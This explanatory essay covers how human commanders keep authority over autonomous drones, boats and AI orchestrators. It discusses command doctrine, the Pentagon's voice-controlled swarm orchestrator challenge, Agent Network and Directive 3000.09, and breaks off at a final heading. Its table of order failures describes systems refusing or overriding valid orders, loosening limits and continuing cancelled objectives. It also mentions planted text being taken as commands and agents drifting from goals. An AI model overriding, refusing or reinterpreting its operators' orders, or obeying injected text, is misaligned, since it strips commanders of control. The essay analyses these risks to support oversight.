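# Human authority over machine subordinates in military command and control

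## Command, control and the machine between them

Command and control is how a military commander directs forces and keeps track of what they are doing. For most of history people did all of this work, with commanders making decisions, staff officers writing orders, and messengers or later radio operators passing them to units to carry out. Armed forces now also field machine subordinates, meaning autonomous vehicles, weapons and software agents that carry out a commander's orders. One person cannot steer many of these at once, so armies are putting further software between the commander and the machines to turn orders into tasks and send back reports. Software is also beginning to advise commanders. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan defence systems and offer commanders options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, *Testing and Evaluation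 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026). A commander keeps authority over a force that includes machines only if her order reaches them with its meaning intact and she can find out when it has not.

### Where command and control part

Suppose a brigade commander has to protect a division while it withdraws. An enemy column is heading for the river behind the division, and she decides to keep that column on the far bank until midnight. She forbids fire on a village beside the bridge and accepts that she may lose vehicles. An operations officer on her staff writes an order for one company to occupy the hill above the bridge by 14:00. The company finds a landslide across the road and reports it. The operations officer sends the company by another route, and it arrives at 14:30.

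Command is the authority to set purposes, limits and priorities for forces, together with responsibility for the result. The purpose, the ban on firing at the village and the losses she would accept were matters of command. Control is directing and adjusting forces as events unfold, within those purposes, limits and priorities. The detour was a matter of control, so it did not need her approval, but shelling the village would have.

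The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) distinguishes command from control in much the same way. It ties command to the lawful authority of an individual, and treats control as the regulation of forces in accordance with that individual's intent. It adds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, which matters a good deal once software is involved. If the operations officer writes down the wrong hill, he answers to the commander, and the commander still answers to the division for the mistake.

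Control also depends on the reports that subordinates send back. An older joint dictionary, quoted in the notes to the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (1996), defined control as pressure meant to ensure that people "respond as directed". By that definition, a commander has control if her orders arrive intact and the recipients obey. The manual itself treats command as the exercise of authority and control as the feedback that lets a commander correct her next decision, which implies that a commander who receives false reports has lost control, however obedient her forces are. The manual's view is more useful here because the software that carries orders down usually carries reports up as well.

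### The chain of command

Orders travel down a chain of command, a line of commanders in which each takes orders from one superior for any given mission and gives orders to the level below. Staff officers are outside this chain. The U.S. Marine Corps gives them no formal authority, though a commander may delegate some of hers to a staff officer. When a company obeys a written order from the brigade's operations officer, it is therefore obeying the brigade commander. Software that does the operations officer's job should likewise have no authority except what the commander delegates to it.

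Chains of command have several levels because one person can direct only so many others. The rule of thumb in a Marine Corps manual is three to seven. The Corps learned this partly from its own rifle squad, which entered the Second World War as a leader and eight marines with no smaller groups inside it. Leaders often could not direct eight people separately in combat. After the Corps introduced the four-man fire team, the squad could grow to thirteen while its leader dealt directly with fewer people. Anyone in charge of fifty drones has a worse version of the same problem, and the obvious answer is to add another layer. But according to the same manual, every node that information passes through delays it and distorts it a little.

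### Intent, and leave to depart from the order

Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name but that he never wrote a whole one himself. He drafted only the paragraph stating his intention. The U.S. Army quotes him to introduce commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when detailed orders no longer fit the situation. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

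In the river example, the intent might be to keep the enemy on the far bank until midnight so that the division can get away. At 16:00 the company commander sees tanks crossing at a ford three kilometres north, which nobody had marked on the map. His radio is dead. If he followed his order to the letter, he would stay on the hill guarding an empty bridge, but because he knows the intent, he can see that he should move to the ford.

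US Army doctrine requires subordinates to depart from their orders when they cannot reach their commander, or when a passing opportunity leaves no time to ask, provided they stay within their commander's intent and report as soon as they can. They should also weigh whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. This is part of mission command, the wider doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Mission command goes back to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

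Armies give subordinates discretion because the person on the spot often sees more than headquarters does, no single commander can keep up with the number of decisions a battle requires, and communications fail. Departing from orders is not good in itself, however. During the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940, junior commanders left their assigned routes and disrupted the march tables on which the whole column relied. General von Kleist threatened offenders with death. He later accepted the resignation of General Guderian, who had repeatedly ignored his directives while winning a good deal of ground. The Army concludes from this that some phases of an operation, such as a crowded approach march or an air assault, need tight control, and others need very little.

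Armies also find the doctrine hard to put into practice. General Townsend, as head of the U.S. Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Technology may be making this worse. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that a senior commander with a live picture of every squad will be tempted to direct the squads herself and skip her staff's advice.

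Can a machine have the same freedom to depart from an order? John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, described the German practice as a contract in which the subordinate serves the superior's purpose and the superior leaves him wide freedom over the means. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes him approvingly but adds the difficulty that a court can convict and punish a commander who errs but not a robot. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that reorders priorities across several levels of command, either because new intelligence has come in or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same in both cases, so the commander can't tell from it which has happened. Between people, the contract relies on shared training and on trust that takes years to build, but a machine can be given the same freedom without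 either.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Military writers usually describe it with Boyd's OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act, and then observe the result. A person is in the loop if she must approve an action before it happens, and on the loop if she watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody approves the machine's action and nobody can stop it.

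When a drone with a person in the loop detects tanks at the ford, it displays the target and waits for her decision. With a person on the loop, it might signal that it will fire in twenty seconds, and then fire unless she intervenes. If she is distracted or dead, the drone will still fire when she is on the loop, but not when she is in it. The twenty seconds are the intervention window, which runs from when a person can first notice a machine's intended action to when that action becomes irreversible. If she has eleven other drones to watch, the twenty seconds may pass before she looks. Richard and colleagues warn against inferring oversight from an operator's presence alone, since delegation among software agents shortens the window and gives her more to supervise.

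Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding will still need a human on the loop. But if the rest of the cycle takes seconds, the human decision becomes the slowest part, and the pressure to remove it grows. They acknowledge this worry when they discuss "hyperwar", fighting so fast that human decisions almost disappear.

A system can be uncrewed without being autonomous. A pilot flies the Predator drone by remote control from a ground station, whereas an autonomous system receives an objective and selects its own actions. Richard and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which can differ between functions of the same machine. For example, a vehicle may choose its own route with nobody watching and still need a person's approval to fire. The label "in the loop" therefore belongs to a particular action, not to a whole weapon.

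### What takes the staff officer's place

An intermediary controller is a system that receives a human order, reformulates it and sends it to machine subordinates. A radio mast that repeats a signal unchanged is not an intermediary controller. An orchestrator is an intermediary controller that splits an order into tasks and assigns them to several machines or software agents.

If an orchestrator replaces the operations officer and the brigade commander gives the same instructions as before, the orchestrator might send four drones to watch the river and six ground vehicles to the hill. It would then have decided how many machines go, where each one stands, and how far the forbidden village extends. People at headquarters and on the hill used to make these decisions. Richard and colleagues observe that orchestrators mediate exchanges that staffs previously managed, and that decision rights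 can move to the software without anyone in the organisation explicitly deciding to move them. Even the choice of which sensor to consult affects the information the commander has to reason from.

The people in the old chain of command passed orders on, but they also queried them, read them back and objected to them, mostly without anyone having designed this as a safeguard. The U.S. Marine Corps opens its manual with a short story that shows this. A battalion commander, looking at a screen, orders a platoon up a ravine. The radio operator relays the order. The lieutenant asks him to say it again, repeats it aloud, and looks at the ravine, which thorn bushes have made impassable. Later she reports twice that the hill she is about to attack is empty, and that the planned bombardment is unnecessary. Elsewhere another lieutenant, asked whether his platoon is in position, answers "Er, roger .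 . . pretty much", and his captain takes the hesitation as a no and sends a sergeant to look. At headquarters the general is too tired to focus on the new operation order, so his chief of staff, who knows what he wants, reads through it before it goes out.

This is fiction that the Marine Corps wrote to teach its doctrine, so it cannot show how often human relays catch mistakes. Some of the checks in it also fail, as when the company overrules the lieutenant and the guns shell an empty hill. But the checks give her superiors a chance to reconsider, and the people in the chain provide them without anyone having to add them. Software has them only if someone builds them in. A readback is fairly easy to build, since the system can display the tasks it has derived and wait for confirmation. The hesitation in a nervous voice is harder to replace. A program may report "in position" in the same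 words whether its evidence is good or poor, unless its designers have made it report a confidence level.

### Four ways an order can fail

An order can fail between commander and machine in four ways.

- **Altered:** the machines receive something other than what the commander ordered. "Do not fire on the village" reaches the ground vehicles but drops out of the drones' instructions.
- **Delayed:** the correct order arrives too late to have its effect. The vehicles learn of the ford after the tanks have crossed.
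- **Refused:** the system receives a valid order and does not carry it out. The vehicles stay on the hill when the commander sends them north.
- **Overridden:** the system acts against a valid human order, or in place of one. The commander tells the vehicles to hold, and they advance.

The last of these is machine override. Human override is the reverse, a person stopping or changing what a machine is doing. A company commander who leaves the hill for the ford has not overridden anyone, because his commander allowed him to act on her intent. The same test applies to machines, and someone with command authority has to decide beforehand how much latitude they get.

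Each failure can come from a fault, deliberate design, enemy interference or a conflict of goals. A fault occurs when the system does not work as its makers intended. In cases of deliberate design, the commander encounters a restriction or an automatic action that someone chose in advance. A conflict of goals arises when the order obstructs an objective that the system is pursuing.

| | Fault | Deliberate design | Enemy interference | Conflict of goals |
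|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Software misreads a map reference | A standard format leaves no room for a caveat | Planted text passes for an instruction | The system loosens a limit that slows its task |
| Delayed | A crashed process holds the message | A rule requires a second person's approval | Jamming blocks the link | The system ranks the order below its current task |
| Refused | A broken sensor reports that movement is unsafe | A rule blocks fire into a protected area | Tampering makes the real commander look like an impostor | The system rejects a halt that would leave its objective unmet |
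| Overridden | An automatic routine starts by mistake | Collision avoidance takes over the steering | False position signals trigger a programmed retreat | The system keeps pursuing an objective that the commander has cancelled |

Systems built on language models take in messages and documents as they work, and the model may treat text planted in one of them as a command. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming data does not catch this, since the hostile text can be well formed. They also cite experiments in which software agents drifted from their assigned goals over long tasks or under pressure from their surroundings. Such drift is one way a conflict of goals can develop after a system has passed its tests.

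Causes can combine, as when an enemy deliberately triggers a safety rule. They also call for different responses. Engineers repair a fault, but a refusal by design may be what the commander's superiors wanted, and repairing it would be a mistake. The commander at headquarters can find it hard to tell the causes apart. She sees that six vehicles have not moved from the hill, and the explanation on her screen comes from the same intermediary that handled the order.

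## How an order reaches autonomous forces through an orchestrator

Suppose a naval commander has an uncrewed boat and a flying drone at sea. She tells the orchestrator that runs them, "Search the strait until 0600, stay 12 miles off the coast, report contacts, do not engage without my word." A human crew could act on that order, but the boat needs coordinates, speeds, times and sensor settings, almost none of which she has mentioned.

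An order to an autonomous boat passes through eight steps: speech or text input, interpretation, extraction of limits, division into tasks, assignment to vehicles, translation into machine-readable commands, execution on board, and the report back. If the boat ends up in the wrong place, the commander has to work out at which step the order changed. A real system may merge several steps into a single model, which leaves fewer points where she can check the order.

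### From her words to a set of limits

If she speaks, a speech-recognition model turns the sound into the most likely words, and she sees a transcript if the interface displays one. Transcription mistakes are the easiest in the whole chain to catch, because she knows what she said and will notice "twenty" where she said "twelve". Typing avoids them, but people in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes off the screen, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, which expected voice to be the hardest part of building such a system.

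Interpretation matches the words to things in the world. "The strait" becomes an outline on a chart, which somebody may have drawn for another purpose. "0600" needs a time zone. A mile at sea is normally a nautical mile of 1,852 metres, but the everyday mile is 1,609 metres. A model that used the shorter one would let the boat come almost three kilometres closer to shore than she meant.

"The coast" is worse, because a strait has two coasts. If she meant both, a strait 30 nautical miles wide leaves the boat only a six-mile strip down the middle, and one narrower than 24 miles leaves it no permitted water. A lieutenant would ask which coast she meant. Strachan, who discusses the American orchestrator project in *Team Players*, points out that robots need unambiguous tasks, but language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. The software might sensibly assume that she meant the hostile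 coast and never display that assumption.

The system then has to extract her limits and store them in a form that planning software can use. The result might look like this.

| Her words | Entry in the mission record | What the software had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Search the strait | An outline on the chart | Where the strait ends at each mouth |
| until 0600 | Stop at 06:00 local time | The time zone, and whether the trip home counts |
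| stay 12 miles off the coast | Keep-out zone of 22.2 km | Which coast, and which kind of mile |
| report contacts | Send a message for each detection | How sure the sensor must be before something counts |
| do not engage without my word | Weapons locked until she authorises | Who may authorise once she goes off watch, and whether jamming is engaging |

Planning software usually distinguishes limits that no plan may break from preferences that a plan can weigh against other goals. Her sentence doesn't make this distinction. She clearly meant the 12 miles as a limit, but if the software recorded it as a preference, the boat could pass at 11 miles whenever that saved enough time. NextGen Defense reports that the American project requires swarms to stay within clearly defined constraints set by the operator, but that only helps if the recorded constraints are the ones she intended.

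At this point, it would be far more useful to show her the right-hand column of the table, which lists everything the vehicles will act on that she did not say, than to repeat her own sentence on the screen. Repeating it would only confirm that the system had picked up her words.

Some of the people involved want generative AI's role to end at about this step. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) quotes people who say OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want the same restriction for generative AI in general. The restriction is worth having, because a model that only translates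 can't steer a boat or release a weapon by itself. But translating an order includes deciding which coast she meant and whether jamming counts as engaging, so a model with no authority over the vehicles can still change the limits within which they operate.

### Dividing the work

Next, the orchestrator divides the search into tasks. With two vehicles, it might make the northern and southern halves of the strait separate tasks. It also has to choose a search pattern and how often to revisit each area, and it might keep one vehicle back to relay radio messages. Each task needs its own copy of the 12-mile limit and the weapons lock.

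Strachan describes research in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory agent, which then generates tasks and assigns roles to a team of underwater vehicles. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for the Brazilian armed forces. An "orchestration core" splits a request and passes the parts to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. These agents make recommendations, and a person must approve any that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The system is so far only a design. Braga and colleagues propose to test a prototype in a simulated exercise and measure, among other things, how long people take to approve its recommendations.

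A similar pause in the strait would let the commander review the plan before anything moved. She could check on a map that the two coloured areas together cover the water. But she would also need to see the timetable to learn that the software had planned one pass every three hours, when she would have wanted one every hour.

### Which vehicle goes where

The orchestrator now has to match vehicles to areas. The usual way is to score every possible pairing and look for the complete set with the lowest total. Suppose the score is the number of minutes the vehicle needs to reach the area.

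| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 4 | 9 |
| Drone | 6 | 5 |

There are only two ways to do this. Sending the boat north and the drone south gives a total of 4 + 5 = 9, while sending the boat south and the drone north gives 9 + 6 = 15. The software chooses the lower total, so it sends the boat north.

In general, *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of giving vehicle *i* task *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the vehicle gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. The software minimises the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all pairs, on condition that every vehicle gets one task and every task gets one vehicle. Ten vehicles and ten tasks allow 3,628,800 arrangements, but the Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, quickly finds the one with the lowest total cost without trying them all. The arithmetic is therefore rarely the problem, and questions should focus on where the costs came from.

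Suppose an engineer has added a penalty of 8 for sending a boat into the northern half, perhaps because patrols damaged one there last year. The boat's score in the north rises from 4 to 12. Sending the boat north and the drone south now totals 17, while the reverse totals 15. The orchestrator picks the lower total, so it sends the boat south and the drone north. The assignments have switched even though the commander gave the same order as before and nobody ordered the switch.

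The two plans were 6 minutes apart, so any penalty above 6 reverses the choice. By entering 8, the engineer in effect decided that avoiding the risk to the boat is worth up to 8 minutes of delay. That may be reasonable, but how much risk to accept is a command decision, like the losses that the brigade commander at the river was willing to take. Here the engineer made that decision in a configuration file, possibly months before the mission.

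The assignment also depends on the rule for combining the costs, which few commanders would think to ask about. Instead of minimising the total, a designer might minimise the largest cost for any one vehicle, so that no area waits too long. With a penalty of 8, both rules send the boat south. With a penalty of 5.5, minimising the total sends it north (14.5 against 15), while minimising the largest cost sends it south (9 against 9.5).

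On her screen, the boat heads south and the drone heads north. Both halves are being searched, so nothing looks wrong. Perhaps she wanted the boat in the north because it can stay beside a suspicious ship for hours and the drone can't. If the display showed both totals and the penalty, she could delete the 8 and restore her original plan in seconds. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helps run the American project, has said that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why", but moving icons show only what it is doing.

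Real planning tools use many more numbers. The US Navy's Optimized Cross-Domain Swarm Sensing software runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination and arrangement of drones and sensors for a mission, according to Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025). Such simulations need assumptions about how well each sensor and vehicle performs, and these can change the choice just as the 8 did. The Navy has demonstrated the software at its headquarters for naval aircraft development, and The Maritime Executive reports a trial in the Coastal Trident exercise.

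### On board and back again

The orchestrator turns each assignment into commands that the vehicle's software can read. The boat might receive a list of positions to pass through, a speed, a radar setting, the keep-out zone and a stop time. Strachan names two systems that turn spoken or written instructions directly into mission plans for underwater vehicles: Word2Wave, from the University of Florida, and OceanChat, from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame.

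Vehicles from different makers may expect different formats, so a mixed fleet needs a common standard or many converters. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a set of standards, divides a vessel's autonomy software into reusable components. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), which helped develop the standards, gives the example of replacing only the hazard-avoidance component. Reusing components saves the Navy from paying for the same software again with each new vessel. However, a boat may respond differently to the same command after someone changes one component.

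AI Spectrum India lists "platform playbooks" among the American requirements, apparently menus of the actions each type of vehicle can perform. If so, when an order matches no entry, the system would have to either substitute the nearest available action or send the order back. The commander normally doesn't see this step, and probably wouldn't understand much of the code if she did.

Once the boat is under way, its onboard software steers around fishing vessels and slows down in rough water. She would not want to approve each of these adjustments. But the same software also determines whether a faint radar return counts as a contact, which directly affects her order. If it reports only detections with at least 70 percent confidence, a wooden boat rated at 60 percent will pass unreported and the strait will look empty to her.

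That confidence threshold may also change during a mission, since the Department of War has asked for drone swarms that can adjust it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). "Report contacts" could then cover the wooden boat at midnight but not at four in the morning. Adjusting the threshold is useful because one that suits a calm sea may produce constant false alarms in a storm, but the commander needs to know when it changes.

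Contact with the boat may also be intermittent. The American project's guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". Her map, for instance, should show the boat's last reported position differently from the software's estimate of its current position.

The drone and the boat then send back reports. The drone films a ship at 02:10, and the boat's radar picks one up nearby at 02:14. Software has to decide whether these are one ship or two, what kind of ship it is, and whether to alert anyone. The commander might receive the line "One contact, probable patrol vessel". She could check the video and radar track behind it if the interface offers them and she has time.

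Strachan opens his article with a fictional engagement in which underwater drones photograph an intruder hovering in deep water. The watch officer recognises the silhouette and asks the software to check. It reports a 98 percent match with a Chinese underwater vehicle. He speaks an authorisation code, and one of the drones rams the intruder and explodes. This officer has looked at the picture himself, but one who saw only the label and the percentage would be relying on the software's identification, even though the drones had waited for his order. The system also has to establish that the voice is his, that he means this contact and not the previous one, and that he isn't talking to the man beside him.

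### The American orchestrator project

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. On 13 January 2026 it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Donovan directs. That group continues Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" across a fleet of different vehicles.

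The orchestrator addresses a staffing problem. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025, but the units operate them one at a time, and commanders can't spare enough people to do that. The US Navy had already tried groups of robots, using about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres in one series of trials and choreographed manoeuvres in another. The orchestrator has to coordinate machines that come from different manufacturers and make some of their own decisions.

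Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. The challenge is run in "sprints" of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Decoder describes five phases over six months, running from software development to real-world testing. The later phases include target acquisition and eventually engagement, so the orchestrator would be handling orders to attack as well as orders to search.

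Donovan's stated aim is for people to command machines as they command each other, in plain language that sets out effects, constraints, timing and priorities, without menus. The sample orders in the guidance to companies vary a good deal in how much they leave to the software. One tells five craft to line up in echelon left, and anyone can check whether they have. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Somebody or something has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't say what the vehicles should do once one crosses the line.

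It is also unclear who will give these orders. DIU's January announcement refers to a battlefield commander, Breaking Defense describes software that any ordinary servicemember could use without special training, and by November the Department was referring to a "single operator". Being able to direct forty vehicles doesn't give an operator a commander's authority, so the system will need to check which limits each user may set or lift. In the strait, a relief operator who takes over at midnight should probably be able to move the boat but not unlock its weapons.

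The competitors' names have become public mainly through the press. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), which calls the contest secretive, reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI are competing. According to The Decoder, the two are working on the whole project together, while OpenAI has a limited role as a partner of other firms. Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Department over how the military could use its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google passed the selection but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). These arrangements affect how anyone would trace a failure. If one firm supplies the translation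 software and another the planning software, the boat may take a wrong turn because of a mismatch between the two, even if each works as its maker promised.

On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch of a six-month competition, the Department announced that it had "advanced" the project. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Department described the project as a software development programme and promised to publish the competition's results when it is complete. The Department gave no figures for how often the software misread an order or how many vehicles one person managed to direct. The orchestrator is therefore still being tested, and there is no public evidence yet of how well it works.

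The organisation around the orchestrator has changed faster than the orchestrator itself. In July the Department of War put all its uncrewed and autonomous systems under one manager who reports to the Deputy Secretary, according to sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The Department also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command in late 2027, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026).

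Parts of the pipeline already exist as products. Strachan mentions Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril. It combines sensor data and lets operators give autonomous systems general tasks. Anura, from Primordial Labs, lets people task uncrewed systems by voice. The company says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for US Army special operators, and it has demonstrated them to reporters.

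### Swarms that divide their own work

A central orchestrator at least produces a plan that somebody can inspect. Swarm Forge, a separate project of the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, asks for AI agents that coordinate the drones' roles among themselves, with control decentralised so that the swarm survives the loss of any one machine. This is a good reason to decentralise, since a single controller would be an obvious target for the enemy. But the division of work may then exist only as messages between drones, and may change whenever a drone goes down.

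The project's solicitation calls for both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command". These are compatible if a person keeps command and leaves most of the control to the machines. Whether they stay compatible depends on how much the swarm can change before a person learns of it. DefenseScoop notes that the solicitation does not explicitly address how the project will work out the missing doctrine.

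The Department has released video of a first test on 8 January 2026, in which one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The two accounts give different impressions of who chose the tanks, but both could be true if the operator chose them and the leader drone then found them. The test was also small and was publicized with a press release. The Department scheduled a larger trial for June, with at least four drones in each swarm and control software from more than one company.

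### Agent Network and the orders not yet given

The Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents, in June 2026. It operates before a commander gives an order like the strait search, and should present her with options within seconds. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads it, together with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and the southern Americas, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

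Even if the Department's announcement is accurate, the system can strongly influence which targets a commander considers without selecting one. For example, the agents might notice odd traffic in the strait and offer three options: search it with the boat and drone, send a crewed ship, or wait. The commander herself chooses the search, but if the software had discarded a fourth option, such as asking a neighbouring coastguard, she would have no reason to notice its absence. The extent of the system's influence depends on whether she can see what it left out, and the Department did not say in its announcement whether she can.

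Agent Network is more than a proposal, but the announcement does not show that commanders already rely on it. According to the announcement, rigorous testing and oversight will take place "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that much of both is still to come. Palantir already handles much of the military's targeting analysis through Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. An intelligence security official from outside the project, quoted in the same article, saw great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but admitted that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

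### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft to fly with its crewed fighters. In June 2026 it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of these drone wingmen, while six other companies compete separately to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

The aircraft beside a pilot may come from one company and the software that controls it from another. Buying them separately lets the Air Force replace poor software without scrapping a good aircraft and avoid depending on a single supplier. But after a software update, the wingman could respond differently to a familiar order while looking the same, whereas a pilot can see when a human wingman has been replaced.

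## What doctrine and law say about who decides

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of War. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was issued when the department was still called the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it covers the design, testing and use of weapons throughout the department, but not the CIA or the police. It doesn't outlaw any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told reporters. He also called it "not a major policy change" from the first version of 2012, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

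### Judgment, and the limits of an engagement

The directive's central rule requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but need not control it manually. Once the person has decided, the weapon may operate by itself. The naval commander could study the shipping in the strait, decide that an armed drone may attack there, and let it choose its own targets until 0600.

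The Department has never defined "appropriate". The phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks, and the Department left it unchanged in 2023, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy. Leaving it flexible makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles must fire within seconds, whereas there is usually time to consult a human when a drone is circling over fishing boats. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the new text repeats the ambiguity of the old one. Without a stated minimum, reviewers will find it hard to show that a weapon involves too little human judgment.

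A more specific rule, and one more useful to a commander, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack one vessel, inside a marked area, before 03:00. If the vessel leaves the area at 02:58, the drone has to stop or ask her.

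However, the drone can only compare its actions with the constraints in its mission record. If the software recorded the wrong coast, the drone may satisfy every constraint it holds and still attack somewhere she meant to exclude. The directive counts this as a failure. Its glossary lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, alongside jamming and bad code, and it defines an unintended engagement by what commanders and operators intended. But the drone cannot detect such a failure, so the duty to stop or ask would never be triggered.

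The directive also requires the display to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements don't oblige the designers to show the operator how the software interpreted her words.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A weapon with a person on the loop therefore still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The commander selects a specific group when she orders the drone to sink the three patrol boats anchored off the northern headland. If she orders it to sink any patrol boat it finds, she has named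 only a class, and the drone has to select the targets itself.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the commander's intentions, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, a similar panel checks the training, the display, a legal review and the results of realistic tests. If engineers later change the algorithms, missions or targets so much that the weapon falls outside what the panel approved, it needs a new review, so someone has to judge whether a software update is that substantial.

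The directive exempts these systems from the senior review, though not from its other rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects such as missiles in a sudden or massed attack;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

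Each exemption is understandable, but together they cover much of what an orchestrator might run. For example, the boat in the strait could carry a gun that fires by itself at approaching drones, and no under secretary would have to approve the gun as long as an operator supervised it.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Department to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require an update when a waiver runs longer than expected, because a temporary exception could otherwise last for years unnoticed.

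### Software that only relays or plans

The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover an unarmed boat searching the strait. Twelve nautical miles is also the usual limit of a country's territorial sea. If the orchestrator picks the wrong coast and sends the boat into hostile waters, it might, without breaching the directive, provoke the clash that the commander's limit was meant to avoid.

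For an armed drone, the answer depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the Department's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. An orchestrator that the drone can't operate without could reasonably count as part of the system, while a planning tool that sends suggestions to a human staff probably would not. The planning tool could become part of the system if somebody connected its output directly to the drones, even if its planning code didn't change.

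Under the directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, draws the operator's attention to them, ranks the ones she has selected and decides when to fire, provided that she decides which to attack. If the software offers her three contacts and she picks one, that counts as selecting the target. The directive requires a display that supports informed decisions, but contains nothing specific about contacts that the software discarded before she looked.

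CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by changing the definition. It argues that the software in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover the orchestrator, but it might also cover a great deal of ordinary headquarters software, because much of it contributes something to a strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

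### The rewrite ordered in 2026

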